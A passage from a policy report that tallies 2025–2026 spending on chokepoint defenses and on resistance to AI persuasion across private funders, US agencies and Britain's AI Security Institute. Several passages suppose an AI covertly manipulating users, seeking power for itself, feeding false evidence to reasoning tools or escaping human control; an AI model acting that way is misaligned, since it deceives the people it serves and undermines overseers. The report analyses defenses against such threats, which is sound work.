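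Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is the only one of these four funders that names an interest close to the information ecosystem, which it calls "reason & democracy". It also gives to animal welfare and AI safety, where it works on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Manifund lists Macroscopic's expected AI safety giving in 2026 as $100 million, but Macroscopic's own figure is "up to" that amount across all its focus areas, so the AI safety part must be smaller.

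It is unclear how much of Macroscopic's money goes to reason and democracy. Its grants run from $100,000 to $15 million, so a single large one could exceed everything SFF gave to the information ecosystem in 2025. Some of the money, such as any grant to improve elections, would probably belong only in the wide count.

The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It planned to direct about $100 million in 2026. Its grants build AI safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia and Europe, and most of this is general AI safety work.

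Some of that work could support compute governance. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Some of these countries are important to the chip supply chain, and others could verify agreements between rivals as neutral parties. If Astralis and Macroscopic each include the whole $10 million in their totals, adding those totals will count it twice.

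The GTR AI Safety Fund, which distributes Jan Beckers's €50 million, supports people and young organizations rather than set projects. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, verification, the concentration of power, and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior. The last of these would cover a study of how people change after months of talking with a persuasive chatbot. The fund's past grantees, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, fit better in the general column.

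These four funders could together give about $400 million in 2026. None of them publishes its grants by purpose, so their funding for information-ecosystem resilience might be anywhere from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars.

### AI tools that help people reason

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organizations, has made this subject a priority. People often confuse it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and pays online creators to make content about AI safety. That content is meant to persuade the public and does little to help people resist persuasion by others.

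The Future of Life Foundation's first sizable effort was the *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a 12-week program in 2025 that offered stipends of $25,000–50,000 to people who would build pilot versions of AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Ten fellows would cost $250,000–500,000, before offices and staff. The foundation described such tools as potentially "decisive in averting existential risk", so the money belongs in the narrow count even though the tools might look like ordinary software.

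Several of the fellows' projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply to readers on Forethought's newsletter. The foundation was still unsure whether to run more fellowships. The person who wrote the reply named the project Deep Future when asked for an example of a tool for scenario planning, which helps people explore where a decision might lead.

In June 2026 the foundation tried a cheaper method, which Sourbut and Jacobson announced in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*: a competition with about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build trustworthy collections of knowledge about real disputes. Under the entry guidance, an entry should help someone reason better about the case, use a method that works on other cases, and improve with better AI or more computing power. Several teams should also be able to build on each other's work. These are sensible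 tests of usefulness, but a method could pass them all without anyone checking whether it holds up when an AI deliberately feeds it false evidence.

The Cosmos Institute and FIRE, an American free-speech group, offered funding for similar tools out of a different concern. FIRE (2025) worried that AI could covertly censor people through ranking rules that bury dissent and flattery that dulls their judgment. In May 2025 the two organizations offered $1 million, part of it in computing credits, for open-source prototypes that a small team could finish in 90 days. Most awards would be between $1,000 and $10,000, so the pool could pay for 100 to 1,000 projects.

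Three possible prototypes were suggested at the launch: an AI that challenges the user's assumptions, a public arena where AI models debate each other, and a tamper-proof log of every answer an AI gives. The log might do the most against covert manipulation. An AI that tells each person something different is hard to catch from a single conversation, but investigators with a complete record could compare what it told thousands of people.

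The Cosmos and FIRE money belongs only in the wide count, because its stated purpose is free inquiry rather than preventing a catastrophe. The narrow count would therefore include a debating tool funded by the Future of Life Foundation but exclude an identical one funded by FIRE.

All these tools have a problem with trust. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that much depends on whether people trust the underlying AI models not to be subtly biased. The reply accepted that some uses may have to wait for more trustworthy models, and suggested tests of a model's "epistemic virtue" to help show whether it reasons and communicates honestly. The reader agreed that such tests matter, but worried more that even a perfectly fair AI would look left-wing to half the public and right-wing to the other half. The reader proposed building a separate model with fully public training data.

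I don't expect public training data to settle the matter, since very few people could inspect it, but the objection points to a more serious weakness, which is that many reasoning tools run on a large company's model. If that model, or the people controlling it, is the source of the manipulation, the tool is likely to fail when people need it. Tools that compare several independent models would be safer, as long as the models don't share the same fault.

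### Foundations that support journalism and democracy

In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which is far larger than any of the reasoning programs. The members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. They pledged $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*), an average of $100 million a year.

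Humanity AI's $500 million is split between "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes from its own budget, and a smaller pooled fund, which makes grants on behalf of the group. The MacArthur Foundation announced one set of aligned grants in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Outsiders can't easily tell which aligned grants a foundation would have made anyway.

The coalition's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. MacArthur's examples of security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, not the protection of networks or model weights, so none of this money counts as chokepoint funding without a closer look at the grant.

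The pooled fund Humanity AI made its first awards in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in grants and another $10 million for a later open call. Nine named organizations got $500,000 each, and the AI Civics program got $3 million.

Two of these awards plausibly help people resist AI persuasion. The Pulitzer Center will train and connect journalists who report on AI, and AI Civics will bring people together in libraries across the country to learn about AI and discuss how their communities should use it. The two awards total $3.5 million. Counting a $500,000 grant to the Council on Foreign Relations, which is partly for informed public discussion of AI, would bring the total to $4 million.

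The other awards have little to do with persuasion or with making people harder to deceive, though they may all be good uses of money. TechEquity will try to hold technology companies accountable for economic harm, Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that adopt AI, and the AI Now Institute will study AI's effects on labor, climate and government.

The open call is further from this report's subject. Humanity AI (2026) launched it in September for community-led projects in education, work or culture, leaving out democracy and security, two of the coalition's five priorities. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also excludes research-only projects and those that mainly teach people to use AI tools. A union or school could still propose lessons on spotting manipulation, but a research-only project to test whether such lessons work would not qualify.

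Press Forward, another coalition, supports local news. MacArthur and the Knight Foundation led its launch in 2023, with more than $500 million pledged over five years. It has even less to do with AI than Humanity AI does, but people in a community with a trusted newspaper can use it to check a chatbot's claims.

### How much of this protects against persuasion

Journalism probably helps most when manipulation leaves evidence that reporters can find. Each user of an AI assistant sees only their own conversations, so they can't tell if it is steering millions of people toward its owner's interests. A reporter who collects many conversations, or finds an employee willing to talk, might notice. Reporters who understand AI are likely to be better at this than the staff of a two-person local newspaper, so the Pulitzer Center and Tarbell grants look more relevant per dollar than general support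 for news.

The case for public education is weaker. Someone who has discussed AI with neighbors at the library may be slower to trust a chatbot, and has other people to consult. But an AI might need to persuade only one engineer or a few officials, whom a library program would rarely reach.

Humanity AI might also reduce the risk indirectly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI's aim as reducing the control held by AI's wealthy developers. If a few companies control the assistants that everyone consults, their leaders could influence public opinion on a huge scale. Stronger oversight would make that harder. It would do less against an AI that manipulates people without its developer's knowledge, and it would also help with many other problems, so this work fits better in the general column.

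### What happens to the private total

The table adds up the information column in steps. It combines grants, plans and pledges from different years, so only large differences are meaningful. It uses the stricter count for SFF and leaves out the Future of Life Foundation's stipends and Macroscopic's reason and democracy grants, whose totals are unknown.

| What the information column includes | Approximate total |
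|---|---:|
| Coefficient, SFF, Lightcone Commons and the Future of Life Foundation's prizes | $10–12 million |
| The same, plus Cosmos and FIRE | $11–13 million |
| The same, plus the Pulitzer Center and AI Civics grants | $15–17 million |
| Cosmos, FIRE and the AI safety donors, plus a year of the whole Humanity AI pledge | $111–113 million |
| The same, plus a year of the Press Forward pledge | $211–213 million |

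Counting the two coalitions makes the information column more than fifteen times larger but has much less effect on private funding as a whole. They would add about $200 million a year, or about an eighth, to Manifund's estimates for 2026, which total about $1.6 billion without the OpenAI Foundation and before removing overlaps.

The third row is probably the best estimate of what these funders spend, knowingly or not, on resistance to AI persuasion, although most of it is Coefficient's planned grants for forecasting and reasoning. Counting the full pledges would treat copyright advice for artists and coverage of town councils as defenses against a manipulative AI, but excluding the foundations entirely would omit some of the few grants that pay people to investigate AI companies and explain what they find.

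Explicit grants for chokepoint defenses are no larger. SecureDNA's $1.5 million, SFF's $4.1 million for chip mechanisms and Coefficient's $1.3 million for screening and security total $6.9 million, or about $18 million with Coefficient's grant for secure enclaves. Judging by grants whose purpose is disclosed, private donors who worry about AI catastrophe don't clearly favor chokepoints over the information ecosystem. They give far more to general AI safety work than to either.

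## The United States government: cyber, chip and DNA-order controls, and the closure of counter-influence offices

Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) $2.6 billion for 2026, compared with a total of about $1.6 billion from the private donors in Manifund's estimates for that year, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. CISA protects federal networks and helps utilities, hospitals and local governments protect theirs, mostly from ordinary criminals and foreign spies. Its budget, like nearly all the federal figures, belongs only in the wide count.

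Federal budget years begin in October and are named for the calendar year in which they end. The president requests an amount, the House and Senate write their own bills, and agencies can spend only what a final law provides. The 2027 figures are still requests and proposals. In September 2026 the House sent the White House a stopgap bill to fund the government through December 11 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

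Three budgets account for most of the chokepoint spending in public documents. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) gives CISA's budget. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) totals cybersecurity spending across all civilian agencies, using a table from the Office of Management and Budget (2026). The third budget is for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives its 2026 and 2027 figures. The 2025 figure is derived from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), which describes a proposed $303 million as $112 million more than the bureau had.

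| Budget | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Bill for 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CISA | $2.87 billion | $2.61 billion | $2.49 billion | $2.4 billion (House) |
| All civilian cybersecurity, including most of CISA | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $12.2 billion | No single bill |
| BIS | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million | $414 million (Senate) |

Spending on chip controls is therefore rising fast from a low base, while cybersecurity spending is roughly flat overall but falling at the agency that helps everyone else.

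### CISA has lost staff faster than money

Reports of the proposed 2027 cut to CISA differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. CyberScoop found $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, and suggested that the two used different starting points. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had no final 2026 budget until Congress passed one four weeks after the request came out. The request is $386 million (13%) below the 2025 level and $118 million (4.5%) below the 2026 law.

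The smallest of these figures best shows what would change from today, but it somewhat understates the loss to cybersecurity. The administration wants CISA to take over work on weapons of mass destruction from an office it proposed to close. That is the main reason the request includes $44 million for research and development, up from less than $1 million in 2025. Funding for CISA's existing work would fall by roughly $160 million.

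CISA's staff has shrunk much more than its budget. The agency had 3,178 employees at the end of September 2025 and 2,285 at the end of March 2026, a drop of 28% in six months, while its budget fell by 9% between the two years. With fewer employees, an agency can still pay contractors and buy software, but it probably can't give as much advice to a small water company that has no security team.

*This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget request could lead to 900 more layoffs at CISA. That number seems too high, given how few staff CISA already has. The request would pay for 2,865 positions, about 580 more than CISA had filled in March, and 301 of the positions it would abolish were already vacant. People on the teams that CISA plans to close could still lose their jobs while it hires elsewhere.

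Which CISA teams get funded matters more for AI risk than the agency's total budget. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA would spend $66 million more on buying technology for a program that protects federal networks, and would add 53 coordinators to work with the states. But it would cut $19.3 million from the team that tests the defenses of critical infrastructure by trying to break in. That could mean 240 fewer tests, a drop of about 60%. The cut would save around $80,000 per test, which is a low price for a test if even a few of them reveal a way to shut down a hospital or a power plant.

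CISA would also cut 75% of CyberSentry, which places sensors on infrastructure companies' networks to detect intruders, although the agency attributes the saving to better technology. A center that builds software for analyzing risks across industries, including risks from new technologies, would lose most of its budget. Together, the changes would move money from protecting the rest of the country toward protecting the government. An AI system, or a criminal using one, would look for the weakest network worth attacking, which is unlikely to belong to a federal department.

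Congress has resisted some of the cuts. It gave CISA $227 million more for 2026 than the administration requested. It seems less generous for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* provides CISA $2.4 billion, slightly less than the request, though it also moves $100 million from earlier budgets to the agency's core work and sets aside $31 million for hiring.

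### What the $12 billion for civilian cybersecurity buys

Most of the money in the wider total pays for agencies to defend their own computers. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to spend nearly $1.1 billion on this in 2027, and the Social Security Administration $330 million. These agencies would need firewalls and security staff even without AI, so the total greatly overstates spending on defense against AI. It also understates spending on national cyber defense, because it leaves out the Pentagon and classified programs.

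Homeland Security accounts for about $3 billion of the total, most of it presumably through CISA, so adding CISA's budget to the $12 billion would count the same money twice. The department's cyber spending would fall by $222 million in 2027, which is nearly all of the $227 million decline planned across civilian agencies. FedScoop also links the overall decline to the cut at CISA.

The requested total is not a reliable forecast of actual spending. For 2026, the administration first asked for $11.7 billion, and agencies are now on course to spend $12.5 billion. A similar difference in 2027 would turn the planned cut into an increase.

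Within that total, the State Department's cybersecurity budget would rise by $175 million in 2027, to $809 million. The increase is nearly three times the annual budget of the department's former office for countering foreign disinformation, which closed in stages between December 2024 and April 2025.

### Chip export controls

BIS would gain more than any other chokepoint agency. Its $450 million request is 91% above its 2026 budget, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* calls the increase the largest investment in the bureau's history. About $152 million would pay for 290 more export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the bureau needs the agents to keep chips from reaching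 China and other adversaries, and that they would pay for themselves through fines.

Fines may not be the best reason to hire enforcement agents. An agent who deters a smuggler collects no fine, and a bureau that needs revenue has a reason to pursue large companies over small traders with little money. If the aim is to stop smuggling, the number of chips smuggled is a better measure, though it is hard to estimate because the sales go unreported.

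Other new staff would help agents find and prove violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* describes 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who would judge license applications and testify in criminal trials. The bureau would have 1,077 positions in all.

Congress will probably approve a large increase for BIS, but perhaps not the full amount requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. For 2026, the House committee proposed $303 million, but BIS received $235 million in the spending package that President Trump signed in January (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

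Only part of this money is for compute governance. BIS also controls exports of many other goods with military uses, and it investigates whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. The bureau's head told Congress in July 2026 that its mission was to protect critical technology and supply chains, and he also discussed its office for foreign technology in American communications networks (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Neither the request nor the Senate bill summary includes a figure for AI chips alone. If half of the bureau's 2026 funding went to AI chips, compute governance would have received about $118 million that year.

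The bureau's workload can grow without a new budget. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent time on one in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule extends chip controls to data centers abroad, so BIS now has to monitor how people use chips as well as where the chips go. Rented use can be harder to detect than smuggling, because a company that rents computing power through a shell company may leave only a false name on a contract, while a smuggled chip is a physical object that an inspector can find.

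Much of the cost of this rule will fall on companies. Data center operators have to identify their customers, apply for licenses and turn away some business, while chipmakers may lose sales. These costs don't appear in the BIS budget and could easily exceed the bureau's entire $235 million. A lost sale also isn't defense spending, because the chips may go to another buyer. The columns therefore exclude these costs, although they are part of what the country pays for the protection.

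### DNA screening costs the government very little

Companies pay almost the entire cost of screening DNA synthesis orders. The government's main tool has been a condition on its research money. Under a 2024 framework from the White House science office, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. The condition affects companies that sell to universities, but it doesn't stop a company from selling unscreened DNA to someone without a federal grant.

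The framework then became much weaker. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Companies that had prepared for the old rules didn't know what the next ones would require. The administration still supported screening, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers that screen and for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

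The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2026, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for companies that make synthetic DNA. Such a law would do more than another framework could, because it would cover customers whom grant conditions can't reach. If IFP's model of attackers is roughly right, a rule that moved the market from partial to near-complete screening would also bring much of the benefit in one step.

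About 50 companies make gene-length DNA in the United States. If each employed two people to review orders, at $150,000 a person, the industry would spend about $15 million a year. The government would need inspectors and perhaps a team to place test orders, which might cost a few million dollars more. Even if these guesses are several times too low, the total would be tiny compared with the cost of cyber hardening.

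Technical standards for screening most clearly need public money, since companies can't easily agree on one on their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has worked with the industry on them, but *Allies or Adversaries?* (Srdanovic, 2026) reports that the 2027 request would cut the institute's funding by $993 million. The institute does many other things, so the cut wouldn't necessarily end its screening work, but that work would have to compete for the remaining money.

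Other kinds of protection against biological threats receive larger sums. The House homeland security bill for 2027, for example, includes $50 million for research on a system to detect them. Like the respirators in Coefficient's biosecurity program, this research falls outside the chokepoint column.

### From the Global Engagement Center to R/FIMI

The State Department's Global Engagement Center was the main federal office for exposing foreign influence campaigns. It grew out of an effort, begun in 2011, to counter terrorist propaganda. President Barack Obama created the center in 2016, when the Islamic State was using social media to find recruits. Congress then made it permanent and, after Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 election, extended its work to propaganda by foreign governments.

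The center had a budget of around $60 million, according to The Star's *US anti-disinformation guardrails fall in Trump's first 100 days*. The center funded research and gave grants to groups such as Graphika, which traces deceptive stories across social media. The center also exposed a major disinformation campaign in Africa. In 2024 it put together an international agreement on countering foreign disinformation that around two dozen other nations backed, according to Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation* (2025).

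The center closed in December 2024 because Congress had not renewed its legal authority. The State Department moved some of its work to a smaller office called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, or R/FIMI, which had about 40 employees and 80 contractors. In January 2025 the new administration ordered a review of the office. In March the department fired the contractors and ended nearly all related contracts. On April 16 it put the remaining employees on paid leave, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the office was closed.

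The department also ended its international work, taking the agreement off its website and later withdrawing from its arrangements with about 22 countries. European governments kept their own counter-influence agencies but lost a partner that had helped connect them. A campaign that uses servers in one country to reach voters in another is harder to trace when governments don't share what they find.

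Some of the people who had helped set up the center thought it had never worked well. A congressional staffer and a former senior Pentagon official told Defense One (*Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare*) that putting it in the State Department was a fatal mistake. The center had no authority over the department's other bureaus. To support a campaign in a country, it needed permission from the team responsible for that country, which had its own priorities. The staffer and the official would have put it in the White House, where it could have coordinated the whole government.

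If they are right, the $60 million bought less protection than one would expect, and a new office with the same budget and place in the bureaucracy would probably disappoint too. The center also had to cover much of the world with less than half of what Russia may have spent on Moldova's election alone.

### The units at the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to dissolve its Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign campaigns, including election interference. The bureau reassigned several dozen officials. That month CISA also put on leave employees who worked on disinformation and election security.

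The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, combined what the intelligence agencies knew about foreign influence campaigns. It recognized that many kinds of actors might run them, including foreign officials, spies, criminal groups, state media and businesses close to a government. In August 2025 Director Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganization that would wind down the center and hand its main functions to other offices.

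No published budgets allow a proper total for these units. The FBI agents would have appeared under counterintelligence, and the intelligence center's spending was mostly secret. Reassigning an agent loses the government that agent's previous work but doesn't necessarily save money, because the salary moves to another part of the same budget.

The administration has also significantly curtailed the Justice Department's enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on political reform. The act requires people who lobby for foreign governments to register and report what they do. It works roughly like customer checks on DNA orders, in that it makes people reveal who is behind an activity and they bear most of the cost. Because the act cost the government little, a comparison of budgets alone would miss this cutback.

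Some programs that closed in the same months were less directly related to counter-influence work. The US Agency for International Development had helped pay for the training of 6,200 journalists in 2023 and supported 707 independent news outlets. The Pentagon canceled 91 social science studies, including its Minerva program, which studied what makes populations prone to conflict or open to American diplomacy. Such research can help people resist propaganda campaigns or run them. A researcher who had worked with Minerva told Defense One that countering Russia and China requires knowing "what actually persuades people".

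### The canceled research grants

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) canceled hundreds of grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including projects on misinformation. People usually quote a figure of 402 grants worth $233 million. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency gave that figure as the saving from canceling grants on diversity, equity and inclusion, so it is a poor guide to the loss for the information ecosystem. It may include some misinformation projects and omit others.

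The 402 grants averaged about $580,000 each. If a tenth of them were misinformation projects of average size, about 40 such grants, worth $23 million in total, would have ended. This is only an illustration, and a proper count would require reading the abstract of every canceled grant. Most NSF grants last several years, so the annual loss would be smaller.

The subjects of the canceled grants are a better guide to the value of this research than the dollar figure. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, lost a grant to study how false beliefs form and how to correct them. Other canceled projects dealt with health misinformation, artificial intelligence and deepfake detection. A correction that works on people misled by a Russian website might also work on people misled by a chatbot. Nobody knows whether it would, which is a reason to fund an experiment to find out.

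This research may therefore have been more relevant to the persuasion route than the Global Engagement Center's work. The center looked for foreign governments and their front organizations, but an AI trying to gain power for itself would not need a foreign sponsor or a public campaign. Research on how people come to believe false things applies no matter who or what is persuading them.

### What Congress has restored

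By late 2026 Congress had restored money to protect elections from hackers, but little to help voters recognize manipulation. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*, a summary of the 2026 bill, describes restored funding for a center through which election offices share information about threats. The center helps small offices that can't track foreign hackers alone. Most of this funding counts as cyber hardening, because the center mainly protects voter rolls, networks and equipment.

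Even this kind of work could shrink again, because the administration's 2027 budget request would abolish CISA's 14-person election security program. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) describes the cuts as aimed at election security, misinformation and work with outside groups. Fourteen salaries are a trivial part of a $2.5 billion budget, so saving money can't be the main reason for abolishing the program.

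No public budget line appears to have replaced R/FIMI's. The intelligence agencies surely still watch Russian and Chinese propaganda and share some of what they learn with other officials. But secret monitoring does little for the voters, journalists or engineers a campaign targets, who need public warnings with enough evidence to be believed.

### The dispute over censorship

The officials who closed these offices argued that the offices themselves were the danger. Rubio wrote that the State Department's office had "actively silenced and censored" the Americans it was supposed to serve, and called the closure a return to the country's free speech principles. Musk had called the Global Engagement Center the worst offender in government censorship. Bondi said she was ending the FBI task force to prevent prosecutors from using it against political opponents.

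Officials from the center denied that it had censored anyone. Security Management notes that Rubio offered no evidence for the charge, and Defense One found no evidence that the center had pressed social media companies to remove conservative speech. The congressional staffer suggested that the idea came from the center's grants to groups that monitor disinformation.

One of these grants partly supports the complaint. In 2021 the center awarded $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization that rates news sites for advertisers. The organization later published a list of the ten American sites it considered riskiest, most of them conservative. The grant paid for work on foreign disinformation, not for the list, but an editor who lost advertising because of the rating could reasonably object that the government had supported the organization that made it.

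CISA dealt more directly with Americans' speech. During the 2020 election it worked with technology companies to combat online misinformation, including by passing on reports of false claims about voting. The companies could ignore these reports, but critics argued that a request from a government agency is never entirely voluntary, especially for a company that the government regulates. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about such contacts, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown the harm required to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

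Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, responded to the charge of censorship by arguing that cutting off research on technology companies shields them from criticism and is itself censorship. Her argument is fair for grants that the government canceled because it disliked the subject, but it's weaker as a defense of R/FIMI, because a government office has no free speech right to keep operating.

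Other critics emphasized what foreign governments would gain. Liana Keesing of Issue One cited the group's research, which found that China, Russia and Iran had spread more than 50 new false narratives in the first months of 2025. Defense One also mentions a poll in which almost a third of Americans believed at least one false claim from Russian state media. The poll came out the week R/FIMI closed, so people had picked up these beliefs while the offices were still working. It shows that the problem is large but also raises some doubt about how much the offices were doing to solve it.

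Both sides accept that the government may investigate foreign spies but may not silence Americans. Cases are harder when a foreign government works through Americans. The Justice Department found that Russia had paid several right-wing influencers, who repeated many of its false claims. Exposing that campaign drew attention to what particular Americans had said, though some of them may not have known where the money came from. An office that avoided all such cases would miss some of the most effective campaigns, but if it pursued them all, it would regularly have to judge political speech.

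The safest course would be to expose the payments without restricting the opinions. Investigators can prove that money came from Moscow without deciding whether a claim about Ukraine is true or asking a platform to remove anything. The Foreign Agents Registration Act already works roughly like this, so cutting back its enforcement is hard to justify on free speech grounds.

The dispute also affects what the government could do about AI persuasion. An agency that checked whether chatbots were steering their users would have to judge which answers were manipulative, and many of those answers would concern politics. A future administration could close such an agency as quickly as this one closed R/FIMI. Network security has faced less political opposition. CISA has shrunk, but both parties still want the power grid protected from intruders.

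### How the two columns compare

The wide count uses figures from before the closures because little of the information column now has a published budget. The table uses 2025 budgets for the chokepoint agencies and a slightly earlier figure of $60 million for the Global Engagement Center. It leaves out the FBI, CISA and intelligence teams, whose costs are unknown.

| What the comparison includes | Chokepoint defenses | Information ecosystem | Ratio |
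|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CISA and BIS against the Global Engagement Center | $3.1 billion | $60 million | 51 to 1 |
| All civilian cybersecurity and BIS against the center | $12.5 billion | $60 million | About 210 to 1 |
| The same, plus all 402 canceled NSF grants at full value | $12.5 billion | $293 million | 43 to 1 |

The first row is the fairest of the three, since it compares agencies whose main job is to protect other people. It still overstates chokepoint funding, because CISA also pays for bomb prevention and school safety. The last row almost certainly overstates funding for the information ecosystem, because it counts every canceled diversity grant as protection against manipulation and several years of research funding as a single year's.

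Counting government broadcasters could change the result more than any of these choices. Voice of America and its sister services had a combined budget of somewhat under $900 million a year before the administration moved to dismantle them in March 2025. Including them would lower the second ratio to about 13 to 1. A count broad enough to include the Department of Veterans Affairs' firewalls should probably include the broadcasters too, although their audience is abroad, so they would do little to protect Americans from manipulation by an AI.

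There is no reliable ratio of chokepoint to counter-influence spending for 2026. Chokepoint spending rose slightly, to about $12.7 billion, and the main counter-influence office had closed. Even if other agencies continued $20 million of similar work out of public view, the ratio would be more than 600 to 1. It could be half or twice that, depending on how much of this work the intelligence agencies still do.

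The narrow count is close to zero in both columns. The counter-influence offices existed to counter Russia, China, Iran and terrorist groups, and CISA's budget isn't aimed at AI catastrophes. Chip controls come closest, but the Commerce Department justifies them mainly as a way to keep advanced technology from rivals. If that also counts as reducing severe risks from AI, the chokepoint column could include up to $235 million for 2026, and the resilience column would have nothing.

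Federal spending therefore looks very different from private giving, where explicit grants for the two kinds of defense were small and of similar size. Most of the federal gap comes from cybersecurity, which the government would have to pay for anyway. Without cybersecurity, the 2025 comparison is $191 million for BIS to $60 million for the Global Engagement Center, or about 3 to 1. In 2026 the BIS figure rose to $235 million and the Center's budget fell to zero.

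## Britain, the European Union and other states that fund both kinds of defense

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and studies how they change people's minds. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is mostly a research body that measures dangers and advises ministers and AI companies. Other parts of government deal with orders for synthetic DNA and with foreign propaganda.

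The European Union also funds both kinds of defense, through separate programs. Sweden, France and Taiwan continued their counter-influence work while the United States closed its offices, so their spending gives some idea of what such work costs.

### The institute's budget and the October 2026 package

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is about one and a half times what the Global Engagement Center had. The institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, but it shares those machines with other researchers, so their value shouldn't be counted in its budget.

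In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million as part of a larger package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no timeframe for the funding. It would raise the institute's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or to £186 million if spent in one.

The package has four headings under AI security, one of which splits in two:

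| Item | Amount | Column |
|---|---:|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect biological threats | £100 million | Neither |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Neither |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Mostly general AI safety |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend networks | £60 million | Chokepoint |
| Center for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million | Chokepoint |

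Cyber hardening gets £130 million of the £415 million, or 31%. The biosecurity money, like Coefficient's respirators, fits in neither column. Nothing on the list is specifically for work on persuasion or disinformation, so any new money for those subjects would have to come out of the institute's share.

This package fits the narrow count better than the American cyber budgets do. Its stated purpose is to protect the country from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models caused security problems during testing. A strict reader might still leave out the vulnerability center, since ordinary criminals could use most of the flaws it will find. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their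 models. The total excludes these credits because they aren't cash.

### How the institute divides its effort

The AI Security Institute does not publish a budget or headcount for each team, so there is no reliable way to tell how much of the £66 million goes to each danger. Its research agenda lists cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence as separate areas, but they overlap. For example, researchers who study whether an AI could escape human control also study whether it could manipulate people into helping it.

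Of the AI Security Institute's teams, Human Influence is the closest to the persuasion route. The institute's 2026 job advertisement *Research Assistant* lists the team's subjects as persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice-giving, flattery and the relationships people form with chatbots. The team runs large randomized trials that compare people who talk to an AI with people who talk to a different version or to none. It has completed what it calls the largest study yet of how persuasive conversational AI is. It has also studied whether people follow chatbots' personal advice, and how a humanlike manner affects the bond between a person and an AI over time.

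The advertised pay allows a rough guess at the team's cost. A researcher in the middle of the pay scale earns about £110,000, and the pension contribution adds about £17,000. Ten such researchers would cost about £1.3 million a year, or 2% of the institute's £66 million budget before the October increase. The team could be half or twice that size, and paying thousands of participants adds to the cost, but the team would have to be very large to use even a tenth of that budget.

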